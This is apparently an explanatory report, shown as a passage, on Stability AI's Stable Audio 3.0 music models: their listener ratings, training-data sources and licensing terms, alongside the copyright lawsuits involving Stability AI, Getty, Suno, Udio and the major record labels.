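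Customers can use the large model only through Stability AI's online service, through its partner fal.ai, or by buying a licence to run it themselves, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. Among rivals in May, Suno could generate tracks of up to eight minutes, ElevenLabs up to five and Google's Lyria 3 Pro up to three, according to the same article.

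### How good is the music?

Evans and colleagues tested the models on 424 written descriptions of instrumental pieces from a public research collection, the Song Describer Dataset. They generated two-minute tracks and asked 14 people to rate a sample of them. These are the average ratings, on what is conventionally a five-point scale:

| | Sound quality | Fit to description | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|
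| Stable Audio 3.0 Medium | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.15 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Large | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.30 |
| Stable Audio 3.0 Small | 3.20 | 3.60 | 3.15 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 3.35 | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.05 | 2.10 | 2.60 |

The medium and large models did clearly better than ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, two open-weight rivals. They also seem more musical than Stable Audio 2.5, though no better at following a description. The test was too small to show whether the medium or large model is better. Stability AI says the large model has the highest musicality, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Stable Audio 3.0 with up to six-minute tracks*. But it led the free medium model by only 0.15 points, and ratings for each typically varied by most of a point. Listeners preferred the medium model's sound quality.

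The choice of rivals also limits the test. ACE-Step and DiffRhythm are built to make full songs, but the researchers gave them only instrumental prompts. They didn't test Suno, Udio or ElevenLabs, so the results support the claim that Stability AI's model is the best open model for instrumentals, but don't show how it compares with the commercial services that most people use.

The automatic tests support the same conclusion but deserve less weight. One uses software called CLAP to score how well a track fits its description. The researchers had trained Stable Audio 3.0 to score higher on their own CLAP model, which may have given it an advantage on this test.

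The medium model follows descriptions less closely at the advertised maximum length. Its score for fit to the description fell from 0.390 for two-minute tracks to 0.275 for tracks of 6 minutes 20 seconds. Evans and colleagues suspect this is because most of the long recordings in the training data are ambient or classical. Somebody who asks for six minutes of house music may therefore get something closer to ambient. A developer with the majors' catalogues would have more long tracks in other styles to train on, such as extended dance mixes and live recordings.

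For sound effects, the researchers used 393 BBC recordings of up to five seconds. The medium model averaged 3.65 for quality and the best rival, Woosh Flow, averaged 3.45, which is close to a tie with so few listeners.

### What is in the training data?

*Stable Audio 3 Medium*, Stability AI's summary sheet for the medium model, lists 1,278,902 recordings. AudioSparx, a library that sells ready-made music and sounds for uses such as films and adverts, supplied 63% of them. The rest came from Freesound, a website where people share sounds under Creative Commons licences, which are standard public permissions for reuse.

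| Source | Licence | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx | Commercial agreement | 806,284 | 63.0% |
| Freesound | CC-0 (no conditions) | 266,324 | 20.8% |
| Freesound | CC-BY (the user must give credit) | 194,840 | 15.2% |
| Freesound | CC Sampling+ (sampling and reworking, with limits) | 11,454 | 0.9% |

The technical report names the same sources for the large model, so the version that Stability AI sells to music platforms was not trained on any extra catalogue. The small models started from the same mixture, but the researchers found that training on sound effects made a small model's music less coherent. For the later stages of training, they therefore used only AudioSparx for the music version and a better-quality selection from Freesound for the sound-effects version.

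Stability AI trained the models on far fewer than 1.28 million pieces of music. The AudioSparx recordings include single instruments and sound effects as well as music tracks, and many Freesound recordings are of things like rain, doors and traffic. Stability AI doesn't say how many of the recordings are music.

Freesound carries a particular risk because anybody can upload a recording they don't own and attach a Creative Commons licence to it. Evans and colleagues describe checking for this in two stages. Automatic tagging software first picked out recordings that seemed to contain at least 30 seconds of music. An unnamed outside company then searched those for copyrighted material, and the researchers removed whatever it found. This should have caught most complete commercial songs, but it could easily have missed a ten-second sample from one, because a recording that short would not have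 reached the second stage. The researchers do not say how many recordings they removed.

Nothing in either document suggests that Universal's and Warner's partnerships with the company contributed any recordings. Music Business Worldwide described those partnerships in May as deals for tools "trained on licensed catalogs". Any such tools would need training data different from Stable Audio 3.0's.

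There may be other suppliers. Stability AI's *Training data*, a page in its user guide, says that the first two versions of Stable Audio used only AudioSparx music, and that the company has since "entered into more data partnership deals", but doesn't name the partners. The page was online by October 2025, so it probably doesn't refer to deals with the majors. Only one commercial supplier provided data for Stable Audio 3.0, so the other deals may have supplied data for an earlier model or one still in development.

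### What does "fully licensed" mean?

Stability AI describes Stable Audio 3.0 as "trained on fully licensed data". By its own account that is true, since every source on the list has some kind of licence. But the company's documents do not show that the musicians agreed to AI training, which a reader could easily assume from the phrase.

People who uploaded recordings to Freesound gave everyone general permission to use them, in many cases years before music generators existed. AudioSparx's musicians had contracts with the library, which made the agreement with Stability AI. All of these musicians could opt out, according to the user guide, but any who missed the email would have been included.

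One of them, Jerry Anders, who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability AI and Navarr Enterprises, the company behind AudioSparx, in December 2025, representing himself. *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025), on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises the suit. Anders alleged that he had ended his dealings with the library, opted out of AI training in 2025 and asked both companies through a lawyer to remove his music, and that they kept using it.

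Anders lost his case, *Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corporation* (2026), in the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina on 23 March 2026. The judge found that his contract with the library already permitted the use, and refused to reconsider on 6 May. In the contract, which was about ten years old, Anders had given the library a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to sub-license his works "for all types of commercial and consumer uses", so the contract did not need to mention AI. New artists were automatically included in outside distribution deals and had ten days to opt out. After that, they could opt out only if the library agreed.

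Anders also pointed to public statements in which the companies called the training programme opt-in or said artists could leave it. The judge held that these statements did not affect the copyright claim because they did not change what Anders had signed. The two sides still disagreed about whether he ever had a reasonable chance to opt out, but the court did not need to decide that.

Navarr then asked for $52,152 in legal fees, which the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina refused in a second order of 6 May. The judge noted that Anders had acted without malice, that his reading of the contract was coherent though mistaken, and that responsibility for the confusion over the public statements "may lie in part with the Defendants". Anders appeared to have earned less than $100 in royalties from the library in ten years.

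Music Business Worldwide mentioned the suit when it covered the launch of Stable Audio 3.0 two weeks later, but did not report that the court had already dismissed it. The decision supports Stability AI's claim to have licensed its data, but it rested on the wording of one contract, and other AudioSparx musicians may have signed different terms. The judge did not decide whether training without any licence would have been lawful.

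The reasoning could still matter to artists signed to the majors. If their contracts are as broad as the one Anders signed, their label might be able to license their recordings for AI training without asking them. Many contracts will be narrower, particularly those that established artists negotiated with lawyers' help.

The first version of Stable Audio shared revenue with rights holders, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI Audio Team Leader resigns due to disagreement over fair use*. Ed Newton-Rex praised Stability AI's support for that project even as he resigned over its view that training on copyrighted works was fair use. Three of the four new models are free to download, however, and it is hard to see what revenue those downloads would produce to share.

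### Who may use the models, and who has legal protection?

Under Stability AI's Community License, users own what they generate and may sell it. Organisations with up to $1 million in annual revenue can use the open models for free. Those with more revenue need an enterprise licence, which includes an indemnity. This is a promise to cover a customer's legal costs or damages if someone sues over the use of the models. The indemnity's value depends on its exact terms and on Stability AI's ability to pay.

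The free licence does not appear to include an indemnity, so a home producer has to rely on the training data being free of copyright problems. The licence also settles ownership only between the user and Stability AI. US copyright law protects only what a human has created, so a track that comes straight from a typed prompt may not qualify.

Stable Audio's generous output rights let users take their tracks to Spotify or anywhere else. Stability AI has even less control over its open models, because it cannot recall a file that someone has already downloaded.

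The company has also published instructions for adapting the small and medium models to a user's own recordings with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original network unchanged. A composer could use it to generate more tracks in the style of their back catalogue. It could also be used on chart hits without permission, and any promises about the original training data would not cover the result.

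### The plugin and the web editor

In August 2026 Stability AI released test versions of two tools for working musicians, which it describes in *Sharing a new way to work with Stable Audio*. One is a plugin for digital audio workstations such as Logic Pro and Ableton Live. It generates audio onto a track at the project's tempo and keeps several takes for comparison. The other is a more capable editor on the Stable Audio website, where users can ask in words for less bass or a later build-up, transform an existing recording into another genre, adjust the separate parts, and export the mix.

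At launch, the plugin ran only on Macs and could only generate audio from text, according to Stability AI's *Stable Audio DAW Plugin Guide*. Stability AI planned to add inpainting, Windows support and a version for Pro Tools, a standard program in professional studios. The sound-effects and medium models run on the user's own computer, while the large model runs online and uses credits from the user's account.

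Music Business Worldwide, citing TechCrunch, reported in May that Stability AI had hired Ethan Kaplan to lead its products for professional musicians. Kaplan had been chief digital officer at the guitar maker Fender and at Universal Audio, a studio-equipment company unrelated to Universal Music Group.

In October, 24matins reported that a coming update would let users hum a melody or beatbox a drum pattern to guide the result. That would suit musicians who find it hard to describe their ideas in words. 24matins also dates the editing software to after the funding round, but Stability AI was already promoting the plugin when it announced the round on 25 August.

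Stability AI does not seem to have released a new music model since May. The top news item on its home page is the August funding round.

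## Is Stability AI free of copyright disputes?

No, Stability AI is defending lawsuits in England and the United States over the pictures it used to train its image models. The photo agency Getty Images is suing it in both countries. A group of visual artists has been suing it since January 2023, and a company that photographs cars sued it in July 2026. All of them say Stability AI used their pictures without permission, much the same complaint the major record labels make about AI music generators.

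### Getty Images in the English High Court

Getty licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. The previews on its websites carry a watermark, and only paying customers get a clean version. Getty accused Stability AI of scraping millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Its evidence included a few images generated by the model that carried copies of the watermark.

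Getty sued Stability AI in London in 2023, and the trial took place in June 2025. High Court judge Joanna Smith gave her decision in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) on 4 November. By then Getty had abandoned half of its case.

| Getty's accusation | Result |
|---|---|
| Stability AI copied photographs to train the model | Getty dropped it |
| The model's output copied photographs | Getty dropped it |
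| Stability AI infringed Getty's rights in its database | Getty dropped it |
| Stability AI brought an "infringing copy" into the UK | Getty lost and appealed |
| Watermarks in the output infringed Getty's trade marks | Getty won a small part |
| Stability AI misled people about a link with Getty ("passing off") | No ruling |

The claim about training failed because UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place there. Getty gave up the claim about output because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced its examples, so Getty already had most of what it could have won. The database claim depended on the other two.

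Getty's remaining argument was about imports. UK law forbids a business to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of someone's work if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. The rule covers goods made abroad. If a foreign factory presses CDs of a Universal album without permission, the CDs become infringing copies when they are imported into the UK, because pressing them there would have been unlawful. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was also an infringing copy, because producing the model's weights (the internal values set by training) in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

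Smith agreed that an AI model can in principle be an "article", the kind of thing the import rule covers, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the case. But unlike a pirated CD, which contains the album, Stable Diffusion does not contain Getty's photographs, and Getty never said that it did. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Smith described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She concluded that they were not an infringing copy.

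Getty's trade mark victory was narrow. Smith found that some output carried watermarks identical to those of iStock, a Getty subsidiary, but only one infringing example of Getty's own watermark, according to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025). All of these watermarks came from older versions of the model. More usefully for other companies, Smith held Stability AI responsible for the watermarks, rather than the person who typed the prompt, because the company controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

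In January 2026 Smith ordered Getty to pay about 70% of Stability AI's legal costs, including an interim payment of roughly £4.4 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI and Copyright*. She also ordered an inquiry into what Stability AI owes for the trade mark infringement.

The High Court's judgment in Getty's case against Stability AI did not decide whether it is lawful to train a model on copyright pictures without permission. In a later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith insisted that the court's order record that Getty had abandoned its main claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Stability AI's general counsel, Christian Dowell, therefore overstated the outcome when he said that the judgment "resolves the copyright concerns that were at the core of the case", a statement reported in NotLtd's *AI firm Stability AI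 wins High Court case against Getty Images*.

In the same ruling, on 16 December, Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Getty does not appear to be challenging the finding that the model contains no copies, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*. The appeal therefore depends on whether something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear it in the week of 9 November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

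Even if Getty wins, Stability AI may be able to avoid the effect of the ruling by offering its model through a website instead of as a download. Getty's argument covers a model that people in the UK download, because the weights enter the country. When people use a model through a website, the weights stay on a foreign server, and Taylor Wessing (2026) suggests that this version would presumably not infringe.

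### Getty's case in California

Getty's American case covers the question it had to drop in London. Getty first sued in Delaware in February 2023, then refiled in August 2025 in the Northern District of California, where Stability AI accepted the court's jurisdiction. Getty says Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty alleges that Stability AI found them through LAION, a public dataset of more than five billion web links with captions.

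Getty made seven claims, and Stability AI asked the court to dismiss all except the copyright claim, the most important. Judge Trina Thompson's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed only one claim on 23 April. In that claim, Getty argued that the distorted watermarks were false copyright information, but the law required it to show that Stability AI intended them to encourage or hide infringement. In its complaint, Getty seemed to treat them as an accident of training. Thompson gave Getty two weeks to try again.

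Stability AI also argued that Getty's trade mark claims were really a copyright claim. Thompson disagreed, because customers who see a Getty watermark on a generated image might think the two companies are connected. Bloomberg Law reports that the judge found the copyright claim strong enough to proceed, but Stability AI had not challenged it at that stage, so the ruling does not indicate who will win on that claim. The two companies have chosen a retired judge as mediator, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, and may settle before the claim is decided.

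The sums at stake could be large for a company of Stability AI's size. For works registered in time, US law allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 each without proof of actual loss, and more if the infringement was wilful. Suppose Getty won on 10,000 eligible photographs, fewer than one in a thousand of those it says Stability AI copied:

10,000 × $750 = $7.5 million

10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million

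The upper figure is almost four times the whole Series B. Nobody knows how many photographs would qualify, and Stability AI may owe nothing if its training was fair use.

### The artists' class action and the car photographs

*Andersen v. Stability AI* was the first copyright suit against generative AI companies. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other visual artists sued Stability AI, along with Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, which they say built products on Stable Diffusion. They want to represent other artists whose work the companies used for training.

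In August 2024 Judge William Orrick dismissed some of the artists' claims but let the central copyright claims go ahead, a decision that Sookman (2024), a Canadian copyright lawyer, called important. Orrick left open whether Stability AI had infringed directly, by copying the pictures itself, or had induced others to infringe by giving them the model. The answer "depends on how Stable Diffusion works and is implemented by users", he wrote (quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case*, 2024). If the artists can show that the model holds recoverable copies of their pictures, then anyone who passes the model on may be distributing those copies. Getty did not try to prove this in London, so we can infer little from Smith's finding about what the artists might prove with different evidence.

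The next major step is a hearing on summary judgment, where each side argues that the facts are clear enough for the judge to decide without a trial. Orrick moved the hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 at Andersen's request. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) listed six other AI cases ahead of Andersen's in the queue for a ruling on fair use.

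Evox Productions, a car-photography company, filed the newest suit about a month before the majors' investment became public. It says Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

### Are the labels funding an argument against themselves?

The majors say AI companies need permission to train on recordings. Stability AI has said that training on copyrighted works in general does not require permission, and Ed Newton-Rex resigned over that position in 2023. If Stability AI persuades Orrick in 2027 that its training was fair use, lawyers for AI music generators will cite the decision against the labels.

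The US music industry clearly believes that rulings about one kind of work can affect another. All of its own suits against AI companies depend on fair use, as Cooke (2026) points out in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle*, and it has filed a brief in a case that authors and newspapers brought against OpenAI. The labels' trade body also backed Thomson Reuters in a dispute about summaries of legal cases, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). By the same reasoning, the majors should want Andersen and Getty to win, but they have bought shares in Stability AI that will probably be worth more if it wins.

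Their investment may also help pay for Stability AI's legal defence, since raising money for one purpose leaves the company with more to spend on others.

The labels also have an interest in Getty winning its appeal in England, because they could then argue that a music model trained abroad on their recordings without permission is an infringing copy once somebody distributes it in the UK. This would help them mainly against downloadable models. Suno's customers use its models online, so a Getty victory would probably give the labels little new to use against Suno.

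Sony is in the most awkward position. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that in July 2026 Sony filed a second suit against an AI music generator, alleging that the company trained on thousands of Sony's recordings. The next month, Stability AI named Sony as a shareholder. Universal and Warner already had a project with Stability AI's music team. Sony has announced no such project, and its shares give it a stake in the whole company, including the image models and the lawsuits.

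This conflict is real but easy to exaggerate. Judges assess fair use case by case, so a ruling on pictures from the open web would not decide the question for music, where the effect on sales could be very different. Other courts may rule first, or Stability AI may settle. The labels also earn billions of dollars a year from their catalogues, so strong copyright protection is worth far more to them than a small stake in Stability AI, and they have no financial reason to hope that it wins on fair use.

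### What can the labels say in reply?

None of the three majors appears to have addressed the conflict publicly. The Next Web and Music Business Worldwide both mentioned the continuing copyright cases when they reported the investment, but neither quoted a label about them. Michael Nash came closest when he said that Universal would consider only products based on responsibly trained models, but he was talking about products rather than the investment, and he said it before Universal announced that it had bought shares.

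The labels could argue that the suits concern image models released under earlier management, and the dates mostly support this. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and both Getty and the artists sued well before Prem Akkaraju took over in June 2024. Smith noted in December 2025 that Stability AI had retired every version of the model relevant to her case. But the company no longer controls many of the copies already in circulation. The Next Web reports that people had downloaded Stable Diffusion more than 350 million times by August 2026.

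Akkaraju did not train the disputed models, but he has run Stability AI while it defended them. The company fought Getty at trial a year after he arrived. On 14 October 2025, about two weeks before announcing its alliance with Universal, it asked the California court to dismiss most of Getty's claims. It won most of the London case five days after the announcement. The new management has not publicly settled or stopped arguing that developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Stability AI, which the labels now partly own, would also have to pay any damages, regardless of who ran it in 2022.

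The labels could also point out that Stability AI's current music models use licensed recordings. The company's published list of sources and the ruling against Jerry Anders support this. It is a good answer to anyone who accuses the labels of backing a music generator built on pirated songs, but not to the complaint about Stability AI's legal arguments. The company can license music and still maintain that it had no duty to license pictures, and it was already doing both when Newton-Rex resigned.

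There is little evidence so far that the labels have changed Stability AI from the inside, though they might argue that shareholders can, and this is possible. They have no board seat and no announced say over training data or litigation. The choice of a mediator in the Getty case is weak evidence of a softer approach, because it appears to predate the August investment and parties to US lawsuits often try mediation anyway. A public commitment by Stability AI to license the pictures for future image models would be much better evidence of the labels' influence.

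## Why do some labels license Suno and Udio while others sue them?

The three majors all bought shares in Stability AI, but they have not treated its two best-known rivals alike. Warner has licensed both Suno and Udio, Universal has licensed only Udio, and Sony has licensed neither. All three sued both companies in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. In early December 2026 the position was:

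| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled and licensed, October 2025 |
| Sony | Suing | Suing |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |

The labels agree that an AI company needs a licence to train on their music, but they disagree about which deals are good enough to accept. Reports attribute Universal's and Sony's stalemate with Suno to money, and Universal also seems to care a good deal about whether users can take the songs they make outside the service.

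### What Suno and Udio do

Suno and Udio generate whole songs, including the vocals. A user types something like "a jazz song about New York", adds lyrics or lets the software write them, and gets a finished song within seconds. Suno, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, released a test version in July 2023 and reached more people that December through Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Uncharted Labs makes Udio.

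When the major labels sued Suno, its free users could make ten songs a day but had no right to sell them. Subscribers paid $8 or $24 a month and could put their songs on Spotify or Apple Music.

Before the labels sued Suno, one of its backers, Antonio Rodriguez of the venture firm Matrix Partners, told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that litigation was "the risk we had to underwrite". He said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with label deals, because he thought it needed to build its product "without the constraints". The labels have since quoted him in court.

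### The June 2024 lawsuits

The RIAA, the major labels' US trade association, coordinated two lawsuits, against Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. Neither company had disclosed its training data, so the labels had to infer it from the songs the services generated.

Universal and Sony describe their test of Suno in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the current version of the Boston suit. They gave Suno the decade, genre, style and original lyrics of a famous record, then compared the results with it. They got 29 songs that resembled Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". One had the rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". Another ten songs resembled "Rock Around the Clock", with many identical notes.

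These matches are striking, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The labels supplied the lyrics, which made the software more likely to produce the usual tune. Suno could also have learned that tune from a cover version. The tune is part of the composition, and the labels were suing over their master recordings.

Producer tags are better evidence. These are short sounds that some producers put in their tracks as a signature. A Suno song called "Rains of Castamere" opened with CashMoneyAP's tag, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the producer. The software could hardly have learned the tag except from recordings that contain it.

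Universal and Sony use the songs only as evidence of what Suno copied in training. They do not currently claim that the songs themselves infringe. Such a claim would be hard to win, because US copyright in a recording covers the actual sounds and lets others imitate them.

Suno soon made much of this investigation unnecessary. In its answer to the suit, it admitted training its program on "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably included" the labels' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Udio made a similar admission, according to AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA Udio copyright case*. Both companies said the copying was fair use.

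The labels asked for up to $150,000 per recording, the most that US law allows for wilful infringement. They listed 560 recordings in the Suno case as examples, so the most they could win was:

560 × $150,000 = $84 million

### Is training on music fair use?

A court weighs four things to decide whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno says it copied the recordings in a back-end process that the public never sees, to make something new. Universal and Sony say Suno copied whole creative works for profit, to generate songs that people will use in place of the labels' own. Nobody disputes that the recordings are creative or that Suno copied entire tracks, so the argument is mostly about purpose and the market.

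US courts have not settled whether AI training is fair use. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in California that Anthropic's training on books was fair and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies, and Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but blamed the authors' weak evidence. Law360 reports that he thought they had a winnable argument that a flood of AI-generated books could dilute the market for their own. Alsup had rejected that argument, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use.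 The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

None of these rulings binds the judges in Boston and New York, who sit in other federal circuits. Music may also be harder for AI companies to defend than books were. Alsup relied on the output of Anthropic's model, Claude, not resembling the authors' books, but a Suno song serves the same purpose as a record and can appear on the same playlists.

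Universal and Sony cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. A judge assessing harm to the market would also want to know how much of this music people play.

### What Universal and Warner got from the settlements

Under its October 2025 settlement with Universal, Udio agreed to train the models for its new subscription service on authorised music. It also stopped letting users download songs they made with its existing product. The companies have not said how much Universal's artists and songwriters will earn.

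Warner's deal with Udio, announced on 19 November, is similar to Universal's. Warner said users would be able to rework only the voices and songs of artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Udio then signed deals with Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, in January 2026 and with the publisher Kobalt in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

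Warner settled with Suno six days later, on 25 November. The main known terms are:

- **Training.** Suno would launch new models built with licensed music and retire the old ones.
- **Downloads.** Suno has since capped the number of songs that subscribers can download each month. They can still take songs elsewhere.
- **Artists' consent.** Artists opt in before Suno can use their voice or likeness, according to AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA v. Suno*.
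- **Payment.** Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers, Robert Kyncl told his staff.

Suno also agreed to buy Songkick, a concert-listings business, from Warner.

Even if a singer does not opt in to letting Suno imitate their voice, their recordings may still be in the training data, because their contract may let Warner license the recordings without asking the singer.

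It is also unclear how Warner will divide the money. A streaming service can count plays and pay for each one, but it is hard to tell which of several million training recordings contributed to a new song. The musicians' union in the United States and Canada has already sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they breached their collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*.

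### The stream-ripping claim

Suno got training audio from YouTube, as it told the labels in May 2025. That September, the labels asked the court for permission to add a claim about how Suno obtained the audio. Judge F. Dennis Saylor granted permission on 18 August 2026, and Universal and Sony filed the new claim a week later.

A YouTube video has two web addresses, one for the page, which anyone can see, and one for the media file that plays on the page. YouTube hides the second address with an encryption method called the rolling cipher, which it changes from time to time. YT-DLP, a free program, can still download the file and save a permanent copy, a practice people in the music industry call stream ripping. Suno admits using YT-DLP but denies that it broke the law.

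Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This is a separate offence from copyright infringement, so Universal and Sony argue that fair use, which is a defence to infringement, cannot excuse what Suno did to get the files. They rely on a 2024 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, which noted that fair use has never guaranteed access by the user's "preferred technique". A film critic, for example, may be entitled to show a short clip in a review without being entitled to break a disc's encryption to get it. A court could likewise decide that Suno was free to train on the recordings but must pay for how it obtained them.

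The claim could also weaken the fair-use defence. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that Universal and Sony will be better placed if they can show that Suno also started with pirated copies, because Alsup accepted Anthropic's training as fair use but not its pirated library. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic took books from pirate sites, while the labels themselves put many of their recordings on YouTube for anyone to play.

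Suno's main objection is that the cipher controls copying, not access, since anybody can watch a YouTube video for free. This matters because the law bans both getting round an access control and selling tools for doing so, but for copy controls it bans only selling the tools. Suno also disputes that the labels have standing, meaning a sufficient legal interest to bring this claim, since the cipher belongs to YouTube.

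In New York, Udio made the same argument about access and copying, and Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Saylor also let a similar claim go ahead in a proposed class action by the country singer Tony Justice. At this early stage, a judge decides only whether the claim would be plausible if the alleged facts were true. Saylor wrote that the final answer would need "a developed factual record" on how the cipher and the tools work, and that the tools might reach the files by authorised means, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

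Damages for stream ripping alone would not ruin Suno. The labels can ask for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, one-sixtieth of the maximum for infringement. If Suno committed one act per recording, the damages would be at most $1.4 million for the 560 recordings in the first suit and about $150 million for the 60,202 in a second. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026. The claim probably matters more to the labels for its effect on the fair-use argument.

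### Suno's v6 models and a second lawsuit

Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026, with Warner, the music company BMG and the French distributor Believe as partners. It had signed Believe the day before. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company would retire its older models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026).

Brody said Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on music licensed from the partners and data from users, with nothing from Universal or Sony. The software makes two versions of every song, and the user data is a record of which one the user seems to prefer. Suno says this data does not include audio that people have uploaded.

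Nine days later Universal and Sony sued Suno again. The second suit lists 60,202 recordings, which the labels say they identified after getting access to Suno's training data, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They had tried to add 61,026 recordings to the first suit. On the same day that he allowed the stream-ripping claim, Saylor refused to let them, because so many recordings would have delayed a decision on fair use. He said the labels could file a separate case.

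Universal and Sony also object to v6 itself. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports their claim that Suno found an indirect way to train it on unlicensed music. The preference data is one possible route. If users were choosing between songs from the older models, their choices could have passed on to v6 some of what those models had learned from Universal's and Sony's recordings. That may not count as copying, because a record of which song a listener preferred contains no music, and copyright does not protect listeners' preferences.

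In its answer of 20 October, Suno again admitted taking audio from YouTube and again pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno said it did not know whether the labels owned all the recordings on their list.

### Who is still suing, and when are the next court dates?

Universal and Sony have two suits against Suno, and Sony has two against Udio. Sony's second Udio suit followed the same pattern as the second Suno suit. In June 2026, Judge Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the original Udio case, so in July Sony filed a new suit over about 30,000 recordings, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

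| Lawsuit | Recordings | Highest possible damages for infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 2024 | 560 | $84 million |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 2026 | 60,202 | $9 billion |
| Sony against Udio, 2024 | 333 | $50 million |
| Sony against Udio, 2026 | About 30,000 | $4.5 billion |

The large figures are best understood as pressure to settle. To award them, a court would have to find that the company wilfully infringed every recording, then grant the maximum for each. At the usual minimum of $750 per recording, the $9 billion case would be worth about $45 million.

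In the first Suno case, both sides must submit initial expert reports by 28 January 2027. Motions that could decide fair use without a trial are due by 22 June, about ten weeks later than the previous deadline, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Suno has asked Saylor to pause the second case until that ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on the request.

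The next deadline in the Udio litigation is 18 December 2026, by which Udio must give Sony a sample of its logs of what users typed and what the software generated. A neutral statistician is helping the two companies choose a representative sample, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs could show how often people ask for something close to a particular artist or hit, which bears on whether Udio's songs replace the originals. The court has adjourned all conferences in the case without setting new dates.

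Suno also faces claims from owners of compositions, whom a settlement with a record company doesn't cover. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Germany, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026. Its Danish and Canadian counterparts have also sued Suno. In August the publisher Round Hill Music sued Suno for damages that it says could approach or exceed $1 billion, and said it does not intend to settle.

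### Why haven't Universal and Sony settled with Suno?

In their complaint, UMG Recordings and Sony say that Suno threatens the market for licensing recordings, dilutes the royalties that streaming services pay to artists, and takes away artists' control over how others use their work. They also want to defeat what they call the "destructive theory that copyrighted music is free for the taking". They say they do not object to AI music made with permission, and that Suno should get licences as other AI companies have.

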